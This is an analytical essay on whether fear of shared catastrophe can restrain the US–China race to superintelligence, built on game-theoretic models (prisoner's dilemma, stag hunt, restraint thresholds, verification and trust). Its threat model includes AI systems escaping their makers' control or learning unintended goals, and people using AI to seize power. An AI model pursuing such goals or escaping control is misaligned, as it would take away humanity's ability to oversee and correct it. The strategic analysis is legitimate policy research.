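# Fear of mutual loss as a basis for restraint in AI development

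## The argument and the ideas it needs

Fear of mutual loss is one reason why rivals in artificial intelligence (AI) development might hold back. Writers on the subject usually have the United States and China in mind, though the same reasoning applies to companies. Each rival wants to be first to build superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because the first to do so might gain a military and economic lead that nobody else could overcome. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes a 2024 report to the US Congress in which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at human level. The programme would be modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The alternative is restraint, which means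 slowing, limiting or stopping the development of the most powerful systems, alone or by agreement.

The argument for restraint starts from the premise that a race to superintelligence could end in a disaster that harms every side, whoever causes it. The usual example is loss of control, in which a system acts in ways its makers did not intend and they can no longer stop it. If each side fears such a disaster more than it wants to win, racing against a rival that holds back is not worth the risk, and each side will hold back too if it is confident enough that the other will. Even states that care only about their own survival have this motive, as Katzke and Futerman stress, because no state would survive human extinction.

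Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Racing carries a real risk of shared catastrophe.
2. Each side counts that risk as worse than the prize is good.
3. Mutual restraint lowers the risk.
4. Each side can be sure enough that the other restrains.

On the first premise, Katzke and Futerman reason from the beliefs of people who want to race, and take no position on how likely loss of control is. Those people expect superintelligence to overpower a great power's armed forces. A system that strong would also overpower its makers if they lost control of it. And for the winner's lead to be decisive, progress near the end would have to be too fast for rivals to catch up, which would leave very little time to develop methods of control. This is a good reply to someone who thinks winning the race would bring an enormous advantage. It is weaker against someone who expects AI to spread gradually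 through the world's economies, because that person expects neither a decisive advantage nor a sudden danger.

The second premise concerns values as much as probabilities. A side's fear of mutual loss is the probability of the shared catastrophe multiplied by how bad the side thinks it would be. If a government thinks one disaster would be fifty times as bad as winning would be good, a 10% chance of it weighs more than a 50% chance of a disaster it thinks would be only as bad as winning would be good. So two governments with the same scientific advice can have different restraint thresholds, the level of danger above which a side prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. The prize can also look very large to the person deciding. The philosophy lecturer Vaughn Papenhausen defends the argument in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026). One reader replied that building superintelligence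 soon could determine whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. Papenhausen answered that government leaders are mostly not thinking about this, but that the heads of AI companies might be.

The meaning of the third premise depends on what counts as restraint. In Papenhausen's model, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, so the danger is zero. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that one of two countries will certainly develop AGI, and that the only choice is between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. Restraint therefore means keeping to the baseline pace, and only the accelerated pace brings the shared danger. They acknowledge that the countries' choices may change if risk turns out not to rise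 with speed. An agreement to go slower would do little to reassure a government that thinks superintelligence is dangerous at any speed.

The fourth premise is needed because restraint is attractive to a country only if its rival also holds back. In all the games that Abraham and colleagues analyse, a country wants to accelerate if it believes that its rival will. They conclude that both sides need verification, meaning inspection, monitoring or technical means of checking that the other keeps to the agreement.

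### Three fears that are easy to confuse

A side in the race has at least three things to be afraid of, and they push it in different directions.

One side in a race may fear an accident that would harm both sides. Scientists developing the first atomic bomb seriously worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. They did the calculations before the test and found the probability small. If it had been large, Germans and Americans would have had the same reason to want nobody to build the bomb.

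A side may also fear the rival's victory. In the book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. He believes "the free world's very survival" is at stake (quoted in Kannegieter, 2024, in the online publication Lawfare). This fear drives racing, and Washington and Beijing do not share it, since each would welcome the victory that the other dreads.

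A government might also hold back because it fears a rival's retaliation or sabotage. Katzke and Futerman warn that a nuclear-armed state that expected an American superintelligence to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might attack American data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. This is ordinary deterrence, in which a government holds back because another party threatens to hurt it. Some strategists want to build a regime on such threats, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, calls it roughly akin to mutual assured destruction.

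The argument from fear of mutual loss rests only on the shared accident, the one event that both sides want to avoid. The physicist Arthur Compton weighed such an accident against a rival's victory when he discussed the danger that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He said that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run the chance of ending mankind.

A state might not agree with Compton. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States on the verge of superintelligence that gives itself a 10% chance of losing control. It thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build the system if the United States abstains, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. A government that cares only about national survival would then build the system, even though it takes the danger to humanity seriously, because 10% is less than 20%. But the 20% is a guess about what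 China will do, and if an agreement brought it below 10%, the same rule would favour restraint.

Much of the literature combines the three fears. Abraham and colleagues treat uncontrolled AGI, misuse of AGI to make weapons, and conflict between great powers as one shared harm. Katzke and Futerman combine loss of control with war and with the danger that whoever commands a superintelligence could overthrow democracy at home. They may well be right that both states should prefer mutual restraint, but their argument rests only partly on fear of a shared accident.

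### The games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is a number that measures how good a result is for a player. When the result depends on chance, the payoff is the average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can still be bad for every player.

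The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed at RAND in 1950 and Albert Tucker later named. In it, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both kept silent than if both betrayed. Papenhausen builds an arms-race version. Making nuclear weapons costs 1, and a side that has them alone takes 2 from the other. If both have them, there is a stand-off and each loses the 1 it spent. In the table below and the two after it, each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second.

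| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A races** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B restrains, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. If B races, A gets −1 by racing and −2 by restraining. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to race, which gives each −1, although both would prefer mutual restraint, which gives each 0.

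Now add a shared catastrophe. Abraham and colleagues model it as a cost that falls on both countries if either one accelerates, and the same can be done here by taking 3 from every payoff in every cell where anyone races:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| **A races** | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

This game is a stag hunt, named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag only if the other will too. In the table, A now prefers restraint if B restrains (0 against −2) and racing if B races (−4 against −5). The game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and the mutual race, and both sides prefer the first. Katzke and Futerman call this game a trust dilemma, and Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game.

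Any loss greater than 1, not only the 3 used here, would make restraint the better reply to a restrained rival, because a side gained 1 in the first table by racing alone. But no loss of this kind, however large, makes restraint the better reply to a rival that races. A loses the same amount in the catastrophe whether or not it joins the race, so it still prefers racing by a margin of 1. Fear of mutual loss can therefore remove the temptation to exploit a restrained rival but not the worry that the rival will race, which is why the argument needs its fourth premise.

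For restraint to be better in every case, a race between two has to be more dangerous than a race by one. Take a further 2 from each side when both race:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| **A races** | −2, −5 | −6, −6 |

A now does better by restraining even if its rival races (−5 rather than −6). This is a harmony game, and its only equilibrium is mutual restraint. Neither side needs a treaty or inspectors. In Papenhausen's basic model, harmony appears only when catastrophe is certain, because only the winner's system matters. He told a reader, in reply to a question, that harmony could cover a range of high risks if the loser's system could also run out of control and destroy everyone.

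At the other extreme is deadlock, in which both sides prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint and so have nothing to agree on.

It is easy to match a real situation to the wrong game. Katzke and Futerman's table for their trust dilemma gives each side 10 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If the row player's number comes first, as is conventional, then when only one side cooperates, the cooperator gets 2 and the defector 0. On that reading, cooperation is better whatever the other side does, so the table shows a harmony game, which doesn't need verification. Their text describes a stag hunt, which does, so the 2 and the 0 have presumably been swapped.

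Rivals' behavior also can't settle whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. A mutual race is an equilibrium of both games, so companies and governments might go as fast as they can in either one. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) grants that the people involved say they are racing and act like it, but she denies that going fast is clearly in their own interest.

### What the nuclear comparison compares

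Under mutual assured destruction, each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even if the other attacks first. This depends on a second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Papenhausen's payoffs for it match those in the stag hunt table above: 0 for peace, −2 for striking first and suffering the retaliation, −5 for absorbing a strike without having struck, and −4 if both strike. A state that expects an attack does better to strike, because it destroys some of the enemy's weapons before they can be launched. If second strikes were perfectly secure, that advantage would vanish and the game would be harmony, which is why a US–Soviet statement of 1990 gave priority to weapons likely to survive an attack. Deterrence can restrain even a state that would win the war. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States might defeat China but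 still be unwilling to lose a major city.

The numbers match, but the loss comes about differently. In the nuclear case, a human enemy has to decide to retaliate, and each side can point to the missiles that would be used. A shared AI catastrophe could happen without an enemy deciding anything. Governments also can't point to anything as visible as missiles to show the danger, and a government that does not believe in the danger will not be deterred by it.

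"Restraint" in nuclear matters can mean three things. A state can decline to build a weapon. It can build the weapon but never use it, as in mutual assured destruction. Or it can agree with a rival to limit how many weapons each has, as in arms-control treaties, while both keep enough to retaliate. The commentator Hunter Ash, whom Papenhausen quotes at length, argues that superintelligence rules out the second option, because for those who fear it, building the system is the same act as using it. A side that declines to build therefore gives up its means of answering a rival that builds in secret. Papenhausen accepts that building is the dangerous step, so he compares building superintelligence to launching a nuclear attack. He considers the decision to acquire nuclear weapons a prisoner's dilemma and the wrong comparison.

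### The breakout objection

Aschenbrenner makes the standard objection to all this. He argues that by the time both governments take AGI seriously enough to worry about its safety, they will also understand that economic and military predominance is at stake, and that a delay of a few months could leave a country behind for good. If the race is close, he thinks any arms-control equilibrium would be "extremely unstable", at least in the early phase around superintelligence, because "breakout" is too easy. In a breakout, one side abandons the agreement and races to build superintelligence before the other can respond. He adds that climate treaties, which he considers a far easier problem, have not gone well. He does not rule out an agreement, but he thinks the odds of a good enough one are slim.

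He attributes the temptation to break out to "the incentive (and the fear that others will act on this incentive)" to race ahead, which combines two separate claims. If the incentive is strong enough, a side will break out even when it is certain that its rival is holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it contradicts the second premise. If only the fear is present, both sides would be content with mutual restraint but cannot rely on getting it. This is a stag hunt in which the sides fail to cooperate, and it casts doubt on the fourth premise.

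Speed makes the fear worse. In many repeated dealings, a cheat can expect punishment in the next round, and Abraham and colleagues note that this threat can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, AGI arrives once and ends the game, so a side that discovers cheating too late has no next round in which to punish it.

Aschenbrenner accepts the first premise. *Situational Awareness* describes reliably controlling AI systems much smarter than humans as an unsolved technical problem and warns that failure "could easily be catastrophic". He expects the race to go ahead despite this shared danger.

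## When the shared danger outweighs the prize

Whether Aschenbrenner is right depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how bad each government thinks it would be compared with the benefit of winning. Papenhausen combines these in a short formula in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*.

### The restraint threshold

In his model, each of two sides either builds superintelligence or holds back. W is the gain from winning safely, L is the size of the loss if the rival wins safely, D is the size of the loss in a shared catastrophe, and p is the probability that the winner's system causes it. If neither side builds, nothing happens and each gets 0. Papenhausen assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so the danger comes only from the winner's system. If both sides race, each has an even chance of winning. A side's payoffs are then:

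- (1 − p)W − pD if it races alone
- −(1 − p)L − pD if it holds back and the rival races
- (1 − p)(W − L)/2 − pD if both race

Mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium if a side that expects its rival to hold back cannot do better by racing alone. Racing alone therefore has to be worth less than 0:

(1 − p)W − pD < 0

Multiplying out the bracket gives W < p(W + D), and dividing by W + D gives the restraint threshold:

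p > W/(W + D)

If a side thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, then D = 9W and the threshold is W/(10W), or 10%. Papenhausen considers this ratio conservative, because the catastrophe would mean a complete loss of human control over the future and probably extinction. He finds it plausible that D is at least 99W, which puts the threshold at 1% or less.

The table below gives one side's payoffs above and below the 10% threshold when W and L are both 10 and D is 90.

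| | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **Both restrain** | 0 | 0 |
| **It races alone** | 5 | −10 |
| **It restrains, rival races** | −14 | −26 |
| **Both race** | −4.5 | −18 |

At 5% the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing alone beats mutual restraint (5 against 0), and racing is also better if the rival races (−4.5 against −14). At 20% racing alone leaves a side at −10, so it prefers to hold back if its rival does. It still prefers to race if its rival races (−18 against −26), which makes the game a stag hunt.

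L is missing from the formula because the threshold compares two situations in which the rival holds back, and a rival that holds back can't win. Suppose L rises from 10 to 100. At p = 20%, racing alone still gives −10, and mutual restraint is still an equilibrium. But a side that restrains while its rival races now gets −98, whereas joining the race would give it −54. The margin in favour of joining has grown from 8 to 44. Fear of the rival's victory therefore doesn't move the threshold, but it does mean that each side must be surer that the other will hold back before doing so itself.

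Hunter Ash claims that deterrence fails unless p is "well north of 50%". Papenhausen replies that the threshold is that high only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. That is correct, but Ash also worries that a rival might build in secret. That worry is about the rival's honesty, so no percentage would settle it.

L does matter when the danger is very small. If W is larger than L, the two sides together gain from a safe race, and both may prefer it to mutual restraint. With W = 10, L = 4 and D = 90, the game is this kind of deadlock until p reaches about 3%, a prisoner's dilemma from there to 10%, and a stag hunt above 10%. The two sides can also have different thresholds, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) derives separate ones for a frontrunner and a laggard.

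The model assumes that mutual restraint brings no danger, which favors restraint. Suppose instead that a third party might still cause the catastrophe, with probability r. Mutual restraint is then worth −rD, and the threshold becomes (W + rD)/(W + D). With D = 9W and r = 5%, the threshold rises from 10% to 14.5%, because danger that would remain under an agreement gives nobody a reason to sign it.

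### When restraint means going slower

The fear of losing does affect the threshold in Abraham and colleagues' model, where restraint means keeping to the baseline pace. The two countries choose their pace once, at the same time. The country that develops AGI first gets A, and the other gets B, a smaller amount from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is still first with probability x, which is less than 50%. The shared harm from acceleration is c.

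When both countries keep to the baseline, each can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that accelerates alone can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c, so accelerating changes its expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game, or stag hunt, if it is less.

If A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3, accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%. Being first is worth 6 more than being second, so the extra 20 percentage points are worth 1.2. The game therefore changes when c passes 1.2. The table gives one country's expected payoffs for values of c below and above 1.2.

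| | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both keep to the baseline** | 7 | 7 |
| **It accelerates alone** | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| **It keeps to the baseline, rival accelerates** | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| **Both accelerate** | 6 | 5 |

A country gains 0.2 by breaking away from mutual restraint when c = 1, but loses 0.8 when c = 2. The report's title, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, therefore fits only the first case.

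Substituting W for A, −L for B and pD for c puts the result in Papenhausen's terms, where p is now the danger that acceleration adds. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if pD is greater than (0.5 − x)(W + L). With D = 9W, L = W and x = 0.3, p has to exceed about 4.4%. That is lower than Papenhausen's 10%, mainly because a country that accelerates gains only a better chance of a prize it might have won anyway. But if losing is five times as bad as winning is good, the threshold rises to about 13%. A country that keeps to the baseline still has an even chance of losing, so the more it dreads losing, the more it has to gain by speeding up. Unlike an agreement to build nothing, an agreement to build slowly leaves this temptation in place.

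The formula also suggests ways to weaken the race without making anyone more afraid. If the winner shared the benefits, A − B would shrink. If speeding up barely raised a country's chance of being first, x would be close to a half. Abraham and colleagues mention that the second mover might do better by learning from the first mover's efforts. If B is greater than A and acceleration still makes a country more likely to be first, keeping to the baseline is better whatever the rival does, which makes the game a harmony game.

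The model subtracts the harm of the disaster from the winner's prize, so the first mover gets A − c. This fits a damaging accident better than extinction, which would take away the prize as well. The model also treats the sizes of the prize and the danger as unrelated, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that strategies could change if a larger prize came with a larger danger.

### Dangers that grow with the prize

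Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence makes sense only if the winner gets a decisive military advantage, and that the same advantage makes the race dangerous. They describe three successive barriers between a state and victory: war with another great power, loss of control over the superintelligence, and the concentration of power at home.

War comes first because it could start before anyone has finished building superintelligence. A rival that can steal the research will keep pace, and one that can't may attack while there is still time. Katzke and Futerman consider and reject three ways the United States might escape this problem. Its rivals might fail to understand what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing to build it. The United States might keep the project secret, but the construction, energy use and supply chains would be hard to hide.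 Or China might hold off from attacking because it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

A state that avoids war still has to control the AI it builds. A militarily useful system would probably have to pursue goals on its own. Its makers would need to specify those goals correctly, and even then it might learn different ones in training. Competition makes this harder by drawing resources away from research on control.

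A state that keeps control of its AI system still faces the last barrier, the risk that the people running the system will seize power. One company, project leader or part of the security establishment would command a system stronger than any army, and would have the same advantage over the rest of the country as over foreign enemies. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely. A hurried and secret project would also leave little time to design checks on the people in charge.

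Because of these dangers, Katzke and Futerman consider the race a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. All three dangers make racing less attractive, but they affect the calculation differently. p and D measure loss of control. War is a further harm from racing, which a state might suffer even if its system would have been perfectly safe. Concentration of power makes victory less valuable, so it reduces W. With W = 10 and D = 90, as before, the threshold is 10%. If racing also brings an expected harm of 5 from war, the threshold falls to 5%. If the political damage at home halves W instead, the threshold falls to about 5%.

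Only loss of control is a fully shared loss. War falls under the fear of retaliation, because one side has to start it. Concentration of power would harm the winning country's citizens, but the few people in command might see the extra power as part of the prize, and the rival country would already have lost, whoever ran the winning one. A government could therefore accept Katzke and Futerman's conclusion mostly because it fears an enemy attack or a coup, and it would change its mind if those fears faded.

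They also understate what the conclusion requires. They say both states prefer restraint as long as there is a "non-negligible probability" of war, loss of control or political upheaval. A 5% chance of catastrophe is non-negligible, but with D = 9W a state would still gain by racing alone.

Katzke and Futerman close the gap by assuming defensive realism, the theory that states seek security above all and do not pursue expansion for its own sake. Such a state wants superintelligence mainly to stop a rival from getting it first. If the rival is holding back, the state has little left to win, so W and the threshold are both close to 0. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption, and some advocates of an American lead want more than security. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who hoped that democracies would use AI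 to gain "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, which left the United States without an equal. A government that wants to repeat that result has a lot to gain from racing against a restrained rival.

### Earlier versions of the dispute

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that compete to build the first AI and must weigh the risk of disaster against the risk of losing. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

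They score a team's own success as 1, a disaster as 0 and a rival's success as 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. They mention that e could be above 1 for teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but they leave that case aside. In the symbols used above, e equals (W + L)/(W + D), so the first example, with W and L at 10 and D at 90, has an enmity of only 0.2.

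Teams in this model cannot decline to build. They can only choose how careful to be, and each weighs a slightly better chance of winning against a slightly higher chance of disaster if it does win. Suppose there are two teams, capability varies at random between 0 and 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If enmity (e) is 1, each team sets its safety at 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If e is 0.5, both take full precautions and the chance is 0. So fear of disaster can make both teams careful without any agreement, but hatred of the rival can make them less careful. With five teams and e at 1, the chance of disaster would rise to 80%.

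Knowledge can also increase the danger. If the two teams with e at 1 learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%. The weaker a team knows itself to be, or the closer it knows its rival to be, the more it skimps on safety. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that reducing enmity helps, for instance through joint projects, shared discoveries or trust between nations. L matters so much in both their model and the RAND model because the teams or countries are always at risk of losing to somebody.

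In TIME in 2023, Grace questioned whether "race" was the right word for AI development. In a classic arms race, she wrote, one party could at least in theory get ahead and win, but with AI the winner might be the AI itself, in which case hurrying is a losing strategy. She also listed facts that a simple model leaves out, including how much safety a slower pace would add, how far one party's precautions protect everyone, and whether coming second would be a small loss or a major disaster. In 2026 Grace compared the companies to chess champions playing chess furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers.

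Her 2023 article also contains a better analogy than the arms race. A crowd stands on thin ice, with riches on the far shore that everyone could reach by walking carefully. One person reasons that sprinting might break the ice and drown them all, but that he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might sprint anyway.

The sprinter's reasoning shows a weakness in the threshold. Each side compares the threshold with its own estimate of the danger from its system, and it may trust its own engineers too much. Let D be 9W again, and suppose that each side puts its own chance of causing a catastrophe at 5% and its rival's at 30%. Each side's estimate of its own risk is below the 10% threshold, so both would race even against a rival that held back. If the true figure is 30% for both, racing alone is a very bad bet for either of them.

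### How bad is catastrophe compared with winning?

The threshold depends only on the ratio of D to W, and it moves a long way when the ratio falls.

| D compared with W | Restraint threshold |
|---|---|
| 99 times as large | 1% |
| 9 times as large | 10% |
| 4 times as large | 20% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Half as large | 67% |

Someone who thinks there is a 15% chance of catastrophe would favour mutual restraint in the first two rows and would race alone in the other three.

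Papenhausen's ratios of 9 and 99 are judgements, which he supports by pointing to how bad extinction would be. A reader of his post objected that W could be as large as D or larger, because a catastrophe would kill everyone now alive, but a safe victory would let the winner use all the resources it could ever reach in space to serve its own values. The reader first set this aside because real leaders do not choose by adding up utilities on a cosmic scale. That seems right, but it also weakens the case for a very large D. Some of the highest estimates of how bad extinction would be count enormous numbers of future people, and a leader who ignores the cosmic prize will probably ignore most of those people too.

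In *Against Racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits, and neglect the alternatives. If they are right about the benefits, W is smaller than it looks and the threshold is lower, even for someone who has never thought about future generations.

It is hard to see what evidence would settle the matter, because nobody can observe how much a government would sacrifice to avoid extinction. The usual way to measure such a preference is to ask what gamble a person would accept. A president who would take a 10% chance of catastrophe for a 90% chance of safe victory, but no worse odds than that, has a D of 9W by definition. But those odds are the restraint threshold itself. A leader can use the formula to make their beliefs and values consistent, and may find that these imply restraint at a surprisingly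 low level of danger, but they can't get the values from the formula.

Katzke and Futerman's realist state considers subjection to an enemy as bad as extinction, so it counts D as no larger than L. Restraint can still be its best choice if it sees little value in defeating a rival that is not racing. But the ratio is then high because W is small, and a change of government could make W large again.

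### Whose gains and losses count

Leaders may also want things their countries do not, such as the much longer life that superintelligence might bring them. The reader who raised this possibility expected leaders to notice it at about the same time as the danger.

A leader of 75 who cares only about his own years of life might expect ten more without superintelligence and hope for a thousand with it. He would lose 10 years in a catastrophe and gain 990 from success, so his threshold is 990/(990 + 10), and he would expect to gain from building it at any chance of catastrophe below 99%. An equally selfish citizen of 30 could accept a delay of twenty years while researchers made the technology safer, and still expect to benefit. The leader would be dead by then, so he wants somebody to build the system soon, and he might not much mind if a rival did it, provided that the rival shared the life-extending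 treatment.

Real leaders have other motives, including their children and their reputations. Companies are a more immediate case. Grace observed in 2023 that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may care a great deal. In a contest between two domestic companies, W is close to 0 for the public, so almost any chance of catastrophe would justify holding both back. But for founders and shareholders, W may be the largest gain of their lives.

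## How sure each side must be of the other

Even when two governments both put the danger of catastrophe above their restraint thresholds, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because each will still race if it expects the other to. The outcome therefore depends on what each government believes about the other. Papenhausen argues in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* that once both sides of a stag hunt are sure of each other, a treaty strictly speaking needs no enforcement, and that the hard part is "verification and assurance".

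### Required trust

Papenhausen does not calculate how sure a side has to be, but the answer follows from his payoffs. Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. In the earlier example, W and L are both 10, D is 90 and p is 20%. If the rival holds back, restraint leaves a side 10 better off, because mutual restraint is worth 0 and racing alone is worth −10. If the rival races, restraint leaves the side 8 worse off, because it gets −26 instead of −18. Restraint is therefore the better choice if 10q is greater than 8(1 − q), which means q has to be above 8/18, or about 44%. This threshold is the required trust, q*.

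In general, restraint saves pD − (1 − p)W if the rival holds back and costs (1 − p)(W + L)/2 if the rival races. Required trust is the cost divided by the sum of the cost and the saving:

q* = [(1 − p)(W + L)/2] / [pD + (1 − p)(L − W)/2]

Fear of the rival's victory had no effect on the threshold, but it has a large effect on required trust. If L rises from 10 to 50, the loss from trusting a rival that races grows from 8 to 24, and required trust rises from 44% to 71%. The table shows required trust at other levels of danger, with D still at 9W.

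| Probability of catastrophe | L equal to W | L five times W |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the threshold) | 100% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% | 93% |
| 15% | 63% | 84% |
| 20% | 44% | 71% |
| 30% | 26% | 51% |
| 50% | 11% | 27% |

A government that has only just crossed the threshold has to be almost certain that its rival will hold back before it does the same, because it would lose very little by racing alone and a great deal by being the only one to hold back. At 20%, a government that gave its rival even odds of holding back would itself hold back if L equalled W and race if L were five times W.

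Katzke and Futerman also argue that the minimum confidence a state needs in its rival falls as the gap in value between mutual restraint and a mutual race widens. Because they think the gap is enormous for superintelligence, they conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and still work. The minimum does fall if the gap widens because catastrophe has become more likely or worse, but not if it widens because defeat has become worse. In the example, raising L from 10 to 50 lowers the value of a mutual race from −18 to −34, which nearly doubles the gap but increases the required trust.

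Under their own assumptions, the required confidence is rather high. Their defensive realist state gains almost nothing from beating a restrained rival and considers subjection as bad as extinction. W is therefore about 0 and L equals D, so the formula reduces to (1 − p)/(1 + p). At a 10% chance of catastrophe, such a state easily passes its threshold but has to be 82% sure that its rival will hold back.

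The RAND model, in which restraint means keeping to a baseline pace, has a simpler formula for required trust. It is the value of a head start, (0.5 − x)(A − B), divided by the shared harm, c. With A = 10, B = 4, x = 0.3 and c = 2, required trust is 60%, and doubling the harm would halve it to 30%.

### Mistrust between sides that both want restraint

Each side also has to guess what the other expects it to do. Suppose China needs to be 44% sure that the United States will hold back, but is only 30% sure. China will then race, although it would rather not. If the American government knows this, it will race too, even if it understands that China would prefer restraint.

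In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explains how such mistrust can arise in a stag hunt, where everyone has the same first choice. A hunter might fear that another hunter doesn't understand the situation, can't resist a rabbit, or doubts somebody else in the group. Voicing the suspicion makes matters worse, because the others then have a reason to expect the speaker to leave.

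States have more to worry about than hunters. Today's leaders cannot bind their successors, so a government may trust the people it negotiates with and still fear whoever comes next. States also face the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. In AI, a government might keep a large reserve of idle chips in case its rival broke an agreement, but the rival would see that the government could use those chips to break the agreement itself.

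According to Jervis, the dilemma is driven most by how much a party loses if it cooperates and the other does not. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today may chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself because it was an island with stable politics, but Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not. Americans later disagreed about how much they would lose by holding back on the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought their country would be safe enough even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage, every country is like Austria and cannot wait for an aggressor to reveal itself.

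A government can also overlook the outcome it would like best. A British army memorandum of 1903 considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and favoured building. As Jervis points out, it left out the case in which neither did. The argument "If we don't build it, they will" also leaves out the possibility that neither side builds.

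In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how a government that wants restraint could prove it. Promises are easy to make, so a government that meant to cheat would make them too. A gesture that requires a sacrifice is better evidence if an honest government would make it and a dishonest one usually would not.

Suppose the United States thinks there is a 30% chance that China would honour an agreement. China then opens its largest data centre to American inspectors. If an honest China would certainly have done this and a dishonest one would have done it only a quarter of the time, the probability rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25), or 63%. That is enough if the United States needs to be 44% sure, but not if it needs to be 71% sure. It is hard to find a gesture that would deter a dishonest government without ruining an honest one. Being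 the first to stop a large training run would be convincing, but it might also be disastrous if a few months' lead could decide the race.

A government's own behaviour also changes q. In *Against Racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted if the opponent is certain to race. But they consider such certainty implausible and add that a state can influence whether its opponent races. A government that announces a Manhattan Project for AGI gives its rival a reason to start one, and may then take the rival's project as proof that racing was the right choice.

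### Punishing a cheat before the race ends

The threat of punishment in a later round can partly replace trust, unless both sides know when the last round will be. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both sides will cheat in it. Since they will cheat then anyway, neither side has anything to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the first.

With AGI, the last round comes at an unknown date, so the threat might still work. Abraham and colleagues examine this by extending their model to many rounds. In each round, both countries choose between the baseline pace and the accelerated pace, and AGI arrives with a fixed probability h. If it arrives, the countries get the payoffs of the one-shot game. If it doesn't, they collect an interim return, such as profits from better AI that falls short of AGI, and play again.

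The countries follow a rule known as a grim trigger. Both keep to the baseline as long as the other does, and if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on. Let C be a country's interim return when both keep to the baseline, M its return when both accelerate, and F its return when it accelerates alone. The baseline pace is then an equilibrium if

c + [(1 − h)/h](C − M) > h(0.5 − x)(A − B) + (1 − h)(F − M)

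The left side is what a cheat loses by starting a permanent race. It includes the shared harm and any fall in interim returns, multiplied by the expected number of rounds before AGI arrives, (1 − h)/h. The right side is what the cheat gains from one round of acceleration before the other country responds.

If interim returns are the same at either pace, the condition simplifies to c > h(0.5 − x)(A − B). With A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3, as before, the harm had to exceed 1.2 in the one-shot game. In the repeated game, if h is 10%, it has to exceed only 0.12, so a fairly mild fear can be enough. The threshold is lower because the head start helps only if AGI arrives in the one round before the punishment begins.

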